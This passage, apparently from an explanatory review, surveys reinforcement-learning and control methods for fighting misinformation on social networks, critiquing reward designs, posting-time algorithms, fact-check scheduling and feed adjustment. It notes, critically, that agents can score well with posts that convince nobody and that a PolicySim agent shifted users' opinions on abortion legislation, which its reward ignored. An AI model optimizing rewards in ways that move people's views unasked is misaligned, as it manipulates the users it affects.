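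Topics raise a similar problem. Qu and colleagues give the most tolerated type of false news in their larger simulation four times the target of the least tolerated, but they weight all deviations equally. The penalty is 0.09 both for a type with a target of 0.1 that runs at 0.4 and for a type with a target of 0.4 that runs at 0.7. If the first were a fake cancer cure and the second celebrity gossip, most people would want a heavier penalty for the first. Weights would be easy to add, but somebody would have to choose them. Qu and colleagues simply call their targets predefined. Who has the authority to define them is discussed later.

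### Counting believers instead of posts

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Network Effect for Fake News Mitigation*, score what people believe at the end of a campaign. At each stage, their agent chooses one user as a debunker, and it gets a single reward after the campaign is over:

V = −log(I/n)

where I is the number of users who then believe the false news and n is the number of all users. They prefer a single reward at the end because the effects of different debunkers overlap, so that nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

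This reward counts people, so someone who sees the same hoax ten times doesn't count ten times. The agent also can't improve its score by increasing the number of posts unless this changes somebody's mind. But the reward depends only on the final state, so a user who believes a false claim about an election for two weeks and gives it up the day after voting counts as a complete success.

The logarithm also makes halving a small share of believers worth as much as halving a large one. Reducing the share from 50% to 25% raises the reward by 0.69, and so does reducing it from 2% to 1%, although in a network of 1,000 users the first reduction changes 250 minds and the second changes 10. An agent that maximized the average reward would also accept gambles that leave more believers on average. A campaign that is certain to leave 10% of users as believers earns a reward of 2.30. One with an even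 chance of leaving 1% or 50% earns 2.65 on average, so the agent would prefer it, even though it leaves an average of 25.5% of users as believers. The agent that Xu and colleagues train is less affected because it learns by imitating its own most successful campaigns, and the logarithm doesn't change which campaigns rank highest. The logarithm does affect the average rewards that Xu and colleagues use to compare their method with others.

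The main difficulty is how to find out what people believe. In the simulator, Xu and colleagues calculate it from exposure. A user who has received more false posts than corrective ones may come to believe the false news, with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

where d is the number of false posts minus the number of corrective ones. The midpoint m is higher for users with more followers, on the theory that they are harder to convince. With a midpoint of 3, somebody who has received four false posts and no corrective ones has a probability of 0.73. Two corrective posts reduce it to 0.27, three to 0.12 and four to zero. The same curve with the signs reversed gives the probability that a user who has received more corrective posts than false ones comes to accept the true news.

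This "belief" is therefore another form of the gap used in the difference reward. However, the two rewards differ for people who already believe the misinformation. If a believer has received equal numbers of both kinds of post, the difference reward is at its maximum, but in this model the believer stays convinced until corrective posts are in the majority. An agent rewarded for reducing belief would keep intervening after an agent rewarded for matching exposure had stopped. Neither paper tests which reward better reflects how people change their minds.

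Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, use a similar reward but pay it out step by step. It is 1 if a user was misinformed in the previous round and no longer is, −1 if the user has become misinformed, and 0 if nothing has changed:

r = mis(t − 1) − mis(t)

Over a whole campaign, these rewards add up to the user's starting state minus their final state, so the agent gains nothing by misleading people and then correcting them. But Huang and colleagues write that rewards lie between 0 and 1, although this formula can give −1. If a programmer replaced negative values with 0 to fix this, the agent would earn a point each time the same person was misled and corrected again.

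Language models play the users in this simulation, and a fifth of them start by posting a misleading claim about gun registration. The agent controls how likely each user's posts are to get through the platform's filter. The agent reduced the share of misinformation from 40% to 24%, while two simpler learning methods reduced it to 26% and 30%. The language models make the users' reactions less mechanical than a fixed curve would, but they only imitate how people change their minds.

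### Exposure, belief or behaviour

The reasons for basing the reward on exposure are mostly practical. A platform knows what it has shown to whom, and an outsider can estimate this from public posts and follower lists. The numbers are available within hours, and a Hawkes model can predict how an intervention will change them. Counting exposures also doesn't require guessing what individuals privately think or assuming anything about persuasion.

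Anyone who rewards exposure still has to assume that seeing a corrective post does some good. But an exposure count gives equal weight to a careful rebuttal from a trusted friend and a slogan from an unknown account, so an agent can score very well with posts that convince nobody.

Belief is closer to what most people care about, but a real campaign could measure it only by asking people, which is slow and covers a small sample. If a model infers belief from exposure instead, the reward has the weaknesses of both the exposure count and the model. Rewarding belief also makes changing people's minds the agent's goal. Wang and colleagues give the example of an educator who wants students to recognize the value of education and maximizes the sum of their opinions. Few would object to that aim, but the formula doesn't define when students are convinced enough.

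Behaviour lies somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues mention that one could count users who share false news as believers, although they don't do so themselves. Sharing is visible and spreads the story further, so it is reasonable to want to reduce it. But some people share a story to mock it, and many believe one without sharing anything. An agent rewarded for reducing shares could succeed while the majority, who share nothing, still believed the hoax.

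It is also possible to leave truth out of the reward altogether. Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, have a recommender minimize the cost

Σ (xᵢ − u)² + ρn·u²·e^(−δa)

where u is the emotional intensity of the recommended post, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ is that of user i's current mood. The first term keeps recommendations close to what users feel, which is supposed to hold their attention. The second penalizes emotional posts, especially new ones. Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty, a is the age of the post, and δ determines how fast the penalty fades. In the simulations, this last number is zero, so new and old posts get the same penalty and only emotion matters.

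The optimal u is then the users' average mood divided by 1 + ρ. With an average mood of 0.78, about where the 100 simulated users start, and a penalty strength ρ of 2.5, the recommender looks for posts with an intensity of about 0.22. Pagan and colleagues tested this on 4,000 labelled statements, half of them false. A language model gave the false statements an average intensity of 0.54 and the true ones 0.38, so choosing calm statements meant choosing more true ones. The share of false news among the recommendations fell by up to 76%, compared with a recommender optimized only for engagement.

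The big advantage of this reward is that it doesn't need labels showing which posts are false. Every other reward described here does, and a later section discusses the consequences. But it works only as long as false posts are more emotional than true ones, because it lets calm lies through and holds back alarming but accurate posts, such as a report of an epidemic. The simulations showed a sign of this problem when the penalty strength rose above 3 and the share of false news went up slightly. Pagan and colleagues say this was probably because the language model had rated some false statements as emotionally neutral.

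## How can an agent act when posts arrive at irregular times?

The 2017 agent can change its intervention only at the start of a stage. If each stage lasts an hour, the agent can't respond to a false post that appears at 12:02 until 1:00. If the excitement from the post decays at a rate of 1 per hour, 62% of the shares it directly triggers will happen before then. For false posts that appear at random times within the hour, an average of 37% of these shares will happen before the agent can respond.

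Stages of six minutes would reduce this average to 5%, but in a stream that averages 0.4 posts an hour, at least 96% of them would have no posts, so the agent would nearly always decide without new information. Learning would also slow down. Wald, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time After Time* that with very short steps, each update changes an estimate very little, because it reflects only what happened in that step. The effect of a reward that comes ten hours after an intervention would have to pass back through a hundred estimates.

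There may be no single good length for the time step. Wald and colleagues give the example of a heart patient who is stable for months and then needs rapid treatment within hours. Rumours can similarly show little activity for weeks and then suddenly spread.

### Control without stages

One way to do without stages is to describe how the intensity changes from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues rewrite the Hawkes process as a stochastic differential equation with jumps. For one user and a decay rate of 1, it is

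dλ = (μ + u − λ)dt + α dN

Here dλ is the change in intensity during a very short time dt, u is the agent's push, and dN is 1 if the user posts in that time and 0 otherwise. Between posts, the intensity drifts towards μ + u, and each post raises it by α. In the earlier example, the intensity is 0.7 just after the noon post and the base rate is 0.2, so the intensity starts to fall at 0.5 an hour without a push and at 0.4 an hour with a push of 0.1. A push therefore takes effect gradually in this model, while in the 2017 model it raises the intensity at once.

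If the stages in the Bellman equation shrink to an instant, the result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a standard tool of control theory. It is usually hard to solve. But if the costs are squares, such as the squared distance from a target, and the system is linear, the best push is a simple function of the current state x:

u = −(v₁(t) + v₂(t)x)/ρ

where ρ is the price of pushing. A computer works out v₁ and v₂ by going backwards from the end of the campaign, and the agent then only has to insert the current state. As printed, however, the algorithm needs the users' intensities for the whole campaign to calculate these coefficients, and it gets them from a list of event times. In live use, somebody would have to forecast the posts still to come.

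Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users whose opinions it had to move from −10 to 1. Its total cost was about 2.5 times lower than that of a method that improves policies by random sampling. It also did much better than value iteration, a standard method that works in fixed time steps, which they attribute to errors from dividing time into steps. The method needs to know how strongly users influence one another, but rough estimates seem to be enough. With parameters estimated from as few as 10 events per user, the cost stayed close to the cost with the true parameters. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the same model had generated the data.

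Zarezade, De and colleagues (2018), in *Steering Social Activity*, use the same mathematics to decide when to post. Their RedQueen algorithm helps one account to stay near the top of its followers' feeds. If the newest posts come first and a single follower matters, the best posting intensity is

u = √(s/q)·r

where r is the number of posts above the account's latest one, s is the importance of being seen, and q is the cost of posting. Suppose √(s/q) is 0.1 an hour. With five posts above its own, the account posts at a rate of 0.5 an hour, or after two hours on average if nothing changes. With ten, the average wait is one hour. A program doesn't need to keep recalculating this rate. Each time somebody else posts, it draws a random waiting time at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and it changes its planned posting time if the new one is earlier. A fact-checker could use this to keep a rebuttal visible.

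Zarezade and colleagues' second algorithm, Cheshire, pays influential users to post and also plans one action at a time. It picks a user and a time for the next paid post, and revises the plan if anybody posts before then. They compared it with the 2016 campaigning method, which plans in stages, in simulated networks of 512 users. The staged method was ahead at first but spent its budget too early. By the end, Cheshire had triggered up to 50–100% more posts than the runner-up. The two methods differ in more than timing, so planning in stages may not explain the whole gap.

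Cheshire needs a Hawkes model with known parameters, while RedQueen needs only the account's position in the feed and the designer's choice of s and q. Both algorithms rely on squared costs, which Zarezade and colleagues chose because they make the equations solvable. A designer who wants to minimize the number of people who see a hoax but no rebuttal can't simply put that goal into the formula.

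### Learning from whole episodes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Upadhyay, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) describes an agent that treats the social network as a black box it can run many times, so the network's parameters need not be known. The designer can choose any reward, not just one based on squared penalties. The agent's policy is a posting intensity, which a recurrent neural network updates after every event, whether the agent's own post or somebody else's. The agent draws its next posting time from this intensity and draws again if another event happens first.

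Training uses a policy gradient. The program runs a batch of simulated episodes and makes the agent's behaviour in the better ones more likely. The logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) of acting at times t₁, t₂ and so on during an episode of length T is

Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t)dt

The first term covers the moments when the agent acted, and the second covers all the time when it could have acted but didn't. The agent therefore learns from waiting as well as from posting.

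Suppose the policy is a constant intensity λ of 0.5 posts per hour and an episode lasts T = 10 hours, so the agent makes five posts on average. The derivative of the formula is n/λ − T, where n is the number of posts, which gives +4 for an episode with seven posts and −4 for one with three. If the first episode earns a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, multiplying each derivative by its reward and averaging gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2, so the program raises the intensity.

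The weakness of this approach is noise. If the rewards were 102 and 101, the average would still be 2, but it would come from +408 and −404, and a slightly different sample could reverse its sign. Subtracting a typical reward first reduces the noise, but a single total is still used to judge every decision in an episode, so the agent needs many episodes.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on recorded Twitter feeds that didn't put the newest posts first. It kept posts more visible than RedQueen did, because RedQueen assumes newest-first order. They could run this test by replaying old feeds and inserting the agent's posts. Replay wouldn't work for a corrective campaign, which aims to get other people to share things, because the people in a recording can't react. Such a campaign needs a simulator. *A Point Process Model for Optimizing Repeated Personalized Action Delivery to Users*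 (2025) uses a recurrent network as the simulator. The network generates sequences of events, the policy chooses an action whenever a sequence contains a request for one, and gradient steps improve the policy.

### Putting a value on waiting

Qu and colleagues also train an agent from experience, but theirs builds a model of the stream so that it can learn from fewer episodes. They formulate the task as a semi-Markov decision process, which, unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, doesn't assume that every step takes the same time. The time until the next state is random and can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

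The agent therefore has to discount by the clock instead of by the number of steps. If the next event comes after a gap τ, the estimated value of the current state is

V = r·(1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ + e^(−ρτ)·V′

Here r is the current reward per unit of time, V′ is the value of the next state, and ρ is now the discount rate. The first term adds up the discounted reward during the gap. The second discounts the next state's value over the length of the gap.

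If the discount rate is 0.1, the reward is −0.5 and the next value is −3, then with a gap of 2 time units the first term is −0.5 × 1.81 = −0.91 and the second is 0.82 × −3 = −2.46, for a total of about −3.36. With a gap of 10, the terms are −3.16 and −1.10, and the total is about −4.26. An agent that counted each event as one step would get −0.5 + 0.905 × −3 = −3.21 in both cases, so it would assign the same value to a short spell of unwanted posts as to a long one.

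A longer gap can raise the estimated value. If the current reward lasted forever, the value would be −0.5/0.1 = −5, and longer gaps move the estimate towards this number. With a next value of −8, lengthening the gap from 2 to 10 raises the estimate from −7.46 to −6.10, because waiting delays something worse.

The formula assumes that the reward stays the same until the next event, but the target-level reward that Qu and colleagues use changes between events because the intensities do. Suppose the intensity of a type of false post has a target of 0.3, has just jumped to 0.9, and decays towards 0.3 at a rate of 1. If nothing else happens for 2 time units, the true discounted penalty is about 0.17, but the formula gives 0.65. Qu and colleagues say that the approximation works well in practice.

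### Modelling the next event

To estimate gaps, the agent needs to predict when the next event will come and how its own actions will change that. Qu and colleagues use a neural version of the Hawkes process. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads the sequence of past events and actions with their times. After each event, it produces three numbers for every type of post: a starting level η, a later level m and a decay rate ζ. The intensity until the next event is then

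λ(t) = softplus(m + (η − m)·e^(−ζ(t − tᵢ)))

where tᵢ is the time of the latest event and softplus is the function ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.

This removes an obstacle in the 2017 model, where letting rebuttals suppress false posts risked making the intensity negative. The network can instead set a low starting level after a rebuttal. With a starting level of 0.5, a later level of 2 and a decay rate of 1, the intensity of false posts starts at 0.97, rises to 1.66 after one time unit and approaches 2.13, so the rebuttal suppresses false posts at first but its effect fades.

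As printed, however, the model can't produce intensities as low as the experiments' targets, which are 0.4 or less. Another function keeps both levels at zero or above, and softplus of zero is about 0.69, so the intensity of each type never falls below that. Anyone rebuilding the model would need to change one of the two functions to reach the targets.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded events as probable as possible. As with the agent's actions above, the formula is the sum of the log intensities at the event times minus the total intensity over the whole period. The program estimates this total by checking the intensity at random times.

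The trained model can generate the next event with a method called thinning. Suppose the intensity is 0.7 just after noon and will fall towards 0.2.

1. The program sets a ceiling that the intensity won't exceed, here 0.7.
2. It draws a waiting time as if the intensity were always at the ceiling. A random number u between 0 and 1 gives a wait of −ln(u)/0.7, so 0.5 gives 0.99 hours.
3. It accepts this time with a probability equal to the actual intensity at that moment divided by the ceiling, which is 0.39/0.7, or 55%. If it rejects the time, it draws a further wait from that point on.
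4. It picks the type of event in proportion to the intensities. If false posts have an intensity of 0.3 at that moment and corrective posts 0.09, the event is a false post with a probability of 77%.

### Improving the policy

The transformer's internal summary of the past serves as the agent's state. When computing this state, the program blanks out the latest action because the agent has not chosen it yet. Two more networks learn to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Both include random noise because the same action can lead to different results.

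The agent repeats the following cycle, after fitting the event model to streams collected with an initial policy:

1. It acts, then records the state, action, gap, reward and next state.
2. It uses these records to improve the two prediction networks.
3. It updates its value estimates with the formula for V.
4. It improves the policy by imagining one step ahead. The event model supplies a gap, and the prediction networks supply a reward and a next state.
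5. When an episode ends, it refits the event model with the new data.

In the fourth step, the program puts the imagined reward and next state into the formula for V. Because both come from neural networks, it can calculate how a small change in the policy would change V, and it adjusts the policy to raise V. Each decision therefore gets its own correction, whereas Upadhyay and colleagues' agent gets one score for a whole episode. However, the update as written seems to treat the gap before the next event as fixed once the program has drawn it. If so, the correction leaves out how an action affects the length of that gap.

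The third step could also use imagined data, but Qu and colleagues got better results with recorded data. They suspect this is because the learned model is biased.

### The simulated fake-news test

Qu and colleagues ran their main test on the two Hawkes simulations described earlier, which had 8 and 16 types of event. Half of the types in each were corrective posts that the agent could insert. Each episode lasted 100 time units. In one setting, the agent could act at regular ticks, which came more often than events. In the other, it could act only after an event, and its post appeared at the next tick. Each algorithm ran ten times, with different random starting points, in each of the four combinations of simulation and setting.

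The new agent was compared with seven others. One was an adapted version of Upadhyay and colleagues' agent, four were general-purpose algorithms that learn without a model, and two (Dreamer and MBPO) learn a model but assume equal time steps. All of them received the same sequences, including the times, and used a transformer or a recurrent network to process them. The new agent got the highest reward in all four tests. In the tests with regular ticks, Upadhyay and colleagues' method came second with 8 types. With 16 types, Dreamer came second and the other six scored around −210.

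These results show that the agent controls this simulator better than the other learning algorithms tested. Qu and colleagues left out the 2017 agent and the stochastic control methods because, they argue, these either need known dynamics or can solve only simple problems. It is therefore unclear how much performance a designer would lose by using fixed stages or a rule like RedQueen's. The scores also don't show how much better the agent does than a moderator who never intervenes. Upadhyay and colleagues' agent was at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it normally chooses its own posting times but here had to act at set moments and could choose only the type of post.

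The new agent can't choose its posting times either. It takes irregular gaps into account in judging a situation, but when it may act only after someone else's post, it can't wait twenty minutes and post during a lull, as Cheshire can. The simulator also makes the task easier than a real platform would, because it calculates the reward from the true intensities. A moderator sees only posts and would have to estimate the intensities from them.

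Qu and colleagues tested the value of counting gaps in an ablation study, which changes one part of a system at a time. They gave soft actor-critic, one of the general-purpose algorithms, the semi-Markov formula for V. This raised its reward, especially when it could act only after events, but the new agent still did far better. Counting the gaps therefore explains only part of the new agent's advantage. They attribute the rest to other features, such as the learned dynamics, but they didn't remove these one by one. Soft actor-critic hardly worked when they replaced its sequence-reading network with a simple one.

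They also tested the agent on a simulator trained on 24,000 sequences of retweets, where it had to decide what an account should post to get its followers' attention. It scored about −10, while all its rivals scored below −40. But the reward is odd because it only subtracts points. Each retweet subtracts 1, 0.2 or 0.1 points depending on its type, and each post by the agent subtracts 0.05, so the best possible score is 0, for an account that never posts and that nobody retweets. A high score shows that the agent can control the stream, but it is weak evidence that the account got attention.

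### Beyond the simulator

Qu and colleagues name bias in the learned model as a limitation. The agent improves its policy using data the model generates, so if the model wrongly predicts that a corrective post will stop a hoax, the policy will learn to rely on that post. Simulating only one step ahead keeps such errors from building up, and Qu and colleagues suggest adding model-free learning to reduce them further. They didn't test the agent on a real platform because this would be difficult and could raise safety and ethical issues.

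The agent may also be wrong about how the influence of past posts fades. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* keeps several running totals with different decay rates to handle streams in which this influence doesn't decay exponentially. In the earlier example, one post from an hour ago and four posts from three hours ago had the same effect on the present but different effects an hour later. With decay rates of 1 and 2, the totals are 0.37 and 0.14 for the single post and 0.20 and 0.01 for the four older ones, so the agent can tell the two histories apart. The agent needs only the event times, the observed state and the costs, and learns the rest by trial and error. In simulations with three kinds of memory, it came closer than two standard algorithms to a benchmark that was given the true parameters. It still makes decisions at fixed intervals, as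 does the recommender that Pagan and colleagues designed to reduce misinformation.

Old records could help test a policy without a simulator or experiments on users. Wald and colleagues estimate what would have happened if someone had acted at different times. Their program goes through a recorded sequence and estimates at each point when the new policy would have acted next. It then jumps to the first moment where the policy and the record differ, and uses its current estimate of everything that follows. These jumps are short when there are many actions and long when there are few, so nobody has to choose a step length. In simulated medical tasks, the method did better than versions with fixed steps.

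It depends on two assumptions that moderators' records may not meet. The records must include timings similar to those of the new policy, and they must contain whatever influenced both the moderators' timing and the outcome. If moderators stepped in whenever a journalist warned them that a story was about to break, and nobody recorded the warnings, their rebuttals would seem to make false stories spread. Moderators' records also offer less to learn from than medical records. A hospital has thousands of patients with mostly separate histories, but the users of a social network influence one another, so its records are closer to a single long case history.

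## Which interventions can the agent choose from?

The 2017 agent's only intervention is to make a few accounts publish more corrective posts. Later researchers have let the agent pick the accounts, decide which stories fact-checkers look at, change what the feed shows, or write the corrections. Some use reinforcement learning, and others use older control theory.

### Choosing who posts the corrections

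A well-connected account may be a poor choice, because its followers may not be the people who see the false posts, and they may ignore what it says. In *Social Reinforcement Learning to Combat Fake News Spread*, Goindani and Neville (2020) therefore have the agent predict how people will respond to each user's posts, measured in likes. A second Hawkes process models the likes alongside the posts, because likes depend on political bias and peer influence. The agent did better with these predictions than without them. But likes show approval, and they may come from people who never believed the false story.

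Goindani and Neville's later clustering paper reduces the number of incentives the agent has to choose. The agent sets separate incentives for original posts and for reposts, and for reposts it decides how strongly to encourage each user to share each other user's posts. With 2,051 users, that makes about 4.2 million numbers at every stage, and there is little data to learn from because most pairs of users never interact. If the agent sorts the users into eight clusters, it needs only 72 numbers, 8 for original posts and 64 for reposts between clusters.

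The agent groups users by payoff and contribution, which it calculates separately for posts and reposts. Payoff is the change in a user's expected reward from one stage to the next. Contribution is the expected reward with the user's incentive minus the expected reward without it. The agent regroups users during training because incentives change how they behave.

It converts a cluster's incentive into incentives for individual users in an odd way. It multiplies the cluster's figure by each user's distance from the cluster's centre, then scales the results to fit the budget. Suppose three users have contributions of 2, 5 and 8 and are otherwise alike. The centre is 5, so the distances are 3, 0 and 3. The users who contribute least and most each get half the money, and the one in the middle gets nothing. Weighting users by their contribution would avoid this.

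The method still did well in tests. Goindani and Neville used two 40-hour Twitter datasets. They fitted Hawkes models to the first ten hours, used simulations for training and evaluation, and kept the last ten hours of real data for a separate check. The score was the correlation reward multiplied by the share of users exposed to false posts who also saw corrective ones, so an agent scores lower if it gives all the corrective posts to a few people.

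| Version of the agent | Score with 749 users | Score with 2,051 users |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model with predicted likes | 67 | 56 |
| Separate incentives for posts and reposts | 78 | 63 |
| The same, with payoff and contribution added to the state | 87 | 81 |
| Clusters based on payoff and contribution, updated during training | 98 | 95 |
| Clusters based on position in the network | 64 | 52 |
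| Random clusters | 56 | 42 |

Much of the improvement comes from measuring what each user adds to the reward. Clustering alone doesn't explain it, since clusters based on users' position in the network did worse than the earlier model, which had no clusters.

To check their agents against real data, Goindani and Neville counted how many people retweeted the users each agent had selected. The users selected by the best agent drew about 1,321 retweeters in the period right after selection, while all other users together drew 440. With random clusters, the selected users drew 570 and the others 713. The best agent can therefore find people whose posts others share. But these people were retweeted without any campaign, so the figures don't show that an incentive would have made anyone share more corrections.

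These agents see the whole network, which an outside campaign can't. Goindani's dissertation, *Social Reinforcement Learning*, adds a decentralised method in which each agent sees only part of the network and extrapolates the rest from its neighbourhood. The method did as well as the centralised approach on two Twitter datasets.

Xu and colleagues' 2022 agent instead decides at each stage whether or not to make each user a debunker. Debunkers then post corrections at a fixed higher rate. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten debunkers from a hundred users, so the agent picks them one at a time. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the long-term reward of choosing each user, and the agent picks the user with the highest estimate.

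The second debunker might have the same followers as the first, so after each pick a recurrent network predicts what the state will be once that debunker has posted. The agent uses this prediction to choose the next debunker, and stops when the remaining budget is too small to add another.

However, the reward in this study doesn't penalize overlap. Suppose debunker A reaches ten people who have each seen one false post, B reaches nine of the same ten, and C reaches six others. A and C reach 16 people, while A and B reach ten. Xu and colleagues use the correlation reward, which counts exposures rather than distinct people. Before averaging, A and B score 19 and A and C score 16, so the agent should pick the overlapping pair. Predicting the next state did improve the results, but probably not by reducing overlap.

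The agent also uses cost only to check whether a user fits the budget. With a budget of 5, it would choose one user who costs 5 and is worth 10 over five users who each cost 1 and are worth 3, although the five are worth 15 together. The 2017 agent avoids this by calculating a score per unit of money.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent on simulated networks and on three sets of Twitter rumours, including one about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. The rumour networks had 98, 322 and 352 users. The data show who posted what and when, but not who follows whom, so the researchers generated the follower links at random. The tests therefore can't show which of the real users would have been good debunkers.

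The agent did better than simpler methods in almost all settings. In the simulated networks, hiring as many cheap accounts as possible did worse than hiring at random, because cheap accounts have few followers. In the 98-user network, where a debunker cost 2.4 on average, a budget of 5 per stage paid for about two debunkers, and some users still received more false posts than corrective ones. With a budget of 10, most users had received more corrective posts than false ones after a single stage. Doubling the budget again made little difference.

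The agent also clearly beat a method that used the same debunkers throughout, as in the 2017 model. But Xu and colleagues picked those debunkers at random, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of changing debunkers at each stage from the benefit of choosing good ones.

### Learning from the best campaigns

Xu and colleagues' 2024 study rewarded the agent only at the end of a campaign. Two standard algorithms, a deep Q-network and proximal policy optimization (PPO), did worse than choosing debunkers at random. Xu and colleagues suspect these algorithms can't handle such a late reward.

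Their own agent imitates its best campaigns instead:

1. It runs a simulated campaign with its current policy.
2. It stores the campaign in one memory if the result is among the best so far, and in another if it is among the worst.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's current choices from those in the best campaigns.
4. The agent changes its policy to make the two harder to tell apart.

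An agent that learns by imitation can also copy choices that had nothing to do with success. If a user was a debunker in 80% of the best campaigns and 85% of the worst, that user probably didn't help, but an agent trained only on the best campaigns would keep picking that user. Xu and colleagues therefore train another model to predict the choices made in bad campaigns. When this model gives a user a higher probability than the policy does, the policy gets a penalty equal to the square of its own probability for that user. For example, if the policy gives a user a probability of 0.3 and the bad-campaign model gives 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. If the bad-campaign model gives 0.1, there is no penalty.

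The agent also keeps a weighted average of the earlier states and choices in the campaign. It can see who has shared what, but not how inclined each user is to share more, so this history gives it some clues about that.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent on two Facebook networks and on artificial Twitter networks with up to 2,500 users. In most settings, the agent left fewer users believing the misinformation than the other methods did, but not when the budget was very small, because so few choices left little to plan. Always picking the user with the most followers worked much better on one Facebook network than on the other, so that rule is unreliable.

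All these results depend on how easily the agent can recruit people in the simulator. In the 2024 simulator, a chosen user immediately accepts the true story and starts to spread it, whatever they believed before. One of the rival methods always picks the most active spreader of the false story, who then starts spreading the true one. The 2022 study by Xu and colleagues assumes that everyone agrees to take part. They note that the agent could choose from a list of willing users instead, but such a list would be much shorter and might contain few people whose followers believe the false story.

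### Choosing which stories to check

Fact-checkers have time for only a small share of stories, so a platform that relies on user reports, as Facebook did in 2016, has to decide when a story has enough reports to send to them. If the platform waits for more reports, it wastes fewer checks on genuine stories, but more people see the false ones.

Kim, Tabibian and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News*, calculate when to stop waiting. Their algorithm, Curb, uses the same kind of mathematics as RedQueen, so it needs no training by trial and error. It sends a story for checking at the rate

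u = m·λ/√q

where λ is the rate at which people are seeing the story, q is the cost of a check, and m is an estimate of how likely the story is to be misinformation:

m = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)·(α + F)/(α + β + E)

Here E is the number of times people have seen the story, and F is the number of times they have flagged it. The probability that a story is false is p₁ if a given viewer flagged it and p₀ if that viewer didn't. Together, α and β represent a first guess about how often people will flag the story.

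In the main tests, viewers flag a false story 30% of the time and a genuine one 1% of the time, and about 15% of stories are false, so p₁ is 0.84 and p₀ is 0.11. Suppose α is 1 and β is 19, which means a first guess that 5% of viewers will flag the story. If 100 people have seen the story and 30 have flagged it, m is 0.30. If none of them have flagged it, m is 0.12.

Suppose people see the flagged story 50 times an hour and the unflagged one 200 times an hour, and √q is 100. Curb checks the flagged story at a rate of 0.15 an hour and the unflagged one at 0.23. If nothing changed, the average waits would be 6.7 and 4.3 hours, so the more popular story would probably be checked first, even though nobody had flagged it. Kim and colleagues consider this caution about viral stories an advantage.

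But the formula makes poor use of strong evidence. With these flagging rates, if viewers judge independently and three of the first ten flag a story, the probability that it is false is 99.8%. Curb's estimate is only 21%, because it averages the probabilities implied by each viewer's reaction alone. An estimate that rises slowly offers some protection against coordinated flagging, but it also sends more checks to popular genuine stories.

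Like RedQueen, Curb picks a random time and keeps the earlier one whenever it draws again. Curb uses this time to schedule a story's check, and it draws again when someone flags or reshares the story. When someone sees the story and doesn't flag it, Curb may postpone the check. If enough people scroll past without flagging, the check never takes place.

Kim and colleagues tested Curb on 46 stories from Twitter and 156 from the Chinese platform Weibo. The data contained posts and reshares but no exposures or flags, so the researchers simulated both. Curb usually prevented more exposures to unchecked false stories than three simpler rules, each based on a single measure (the number of flags, the share of viewers who flagged, or the story's popularity). Those rules often reacted only after a false story had gone viral. Curb did about as well as a version that knew the true flagging rates.

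However, the conditions were generous. In one comparison, fact-checkers examined about 15 of the Twitter stories (a third) and 64 of the Weibo stories (two fifths). No platform could check that large a share of what people post. In the model, a check also takes no time, and people who see a story after it has been checked don't count as exposed to unverified information, even if they don't believe the verdict.

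### Changing the feed

A platform can also act without fact-checkers or debunkers by changing what it recommends. The cut of up to 76% in false recommendations that Pagan and colleagues achieved by penalizing emotional posts depends on how users react, because the recommender follows their moods and also changes them. Each user's next mood is

(1 − s)·(friends' influence + recommender's influence) + s·(starting mood)

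where s is the user's stubbornness. Suppose a user with a stubbornness of 0.05 starts with an emotional intensity of 0.8, as do their friends, and the friends and the recommender have equal influence. A post with an intensity of 0.2 lowers the user's mood to 0.52 in a single step. A post with an intensity of 0.8 would leave it unchanged.

The simulated users start in highly emotional moods, so the baseline recommender, which optimizes only for engagement, picks emotional posts, many of which are false. If users started calmer, it would recommend fewer false posts, and the penalty would help less. The simulated recommender also sends everyone posts of the same emotional intensity at a given time, whereas real feeds are personalized.

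Pagan and colleagues tried two controllers. One uses only the users' current moods, and the other plans 50 steps ahead and requires data on how strongly users influence one another and how stubborn they are. The results were almost identical, so a platform could use the simpler one and avoid measuring stubbornness, which would be very hard.

They also simulated a group of six users, one of whom had an extreme mood that hardly changed. The share of false posts fell by up to about 70%, and the extreme user affected the other five less. Typical users were no less engaged as the penalty increased. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved engagement for the majority, but they measure engagement by how closely recommendations match users' moods, and the median mismatch hardly changed. A close match also doesn't prove that people like calmer posts, because the recommender has changed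 their moods.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Twitter data to make the simulated users in PolicySim behave more like real people. The model first learned to reproduce real users' posts and actions, then to prefer their real reactions to alternatives that an untrained model had generated. After both steps, it chose the same type of action as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 61% before training and 36% for random choices, though the results varied a lot.

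The agent sets the probability that each user's posts get past the filter. It uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that tries to maximize the next reward without planning for later ones. One neural network predicts the reward of each option, and a second estimates how much too low that prediction is. The agent prefers an option with a predicted reward of 0.3 and a likely underestimate of 0.2 to one with a predicted reward of 0.4 and no expected error. This makes the agent try options it knows little about.

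The simplest bandit, which mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something at random, reduced misinformation by almost as much, so most of the benefit came from limiting users' reach rather than from a more sophisticated learning algorithm. Limiting reach is also much harsher than adding corrective posts. Because the probability is set for each user, not each post, somebody who shares one false claim can lose readers for everything else they write.

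Another PolicySim experiment shows that an agent can change things it wasn't designed to change. The agent adjusted recommendations to increase civil interactions between users with opposing views on anti-abortion legislation. The share of such interactions rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell. But the average opinion also moved towards support for the legislation, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward didn't include the average opinion, so the agent wasn't penalized for shifting it.

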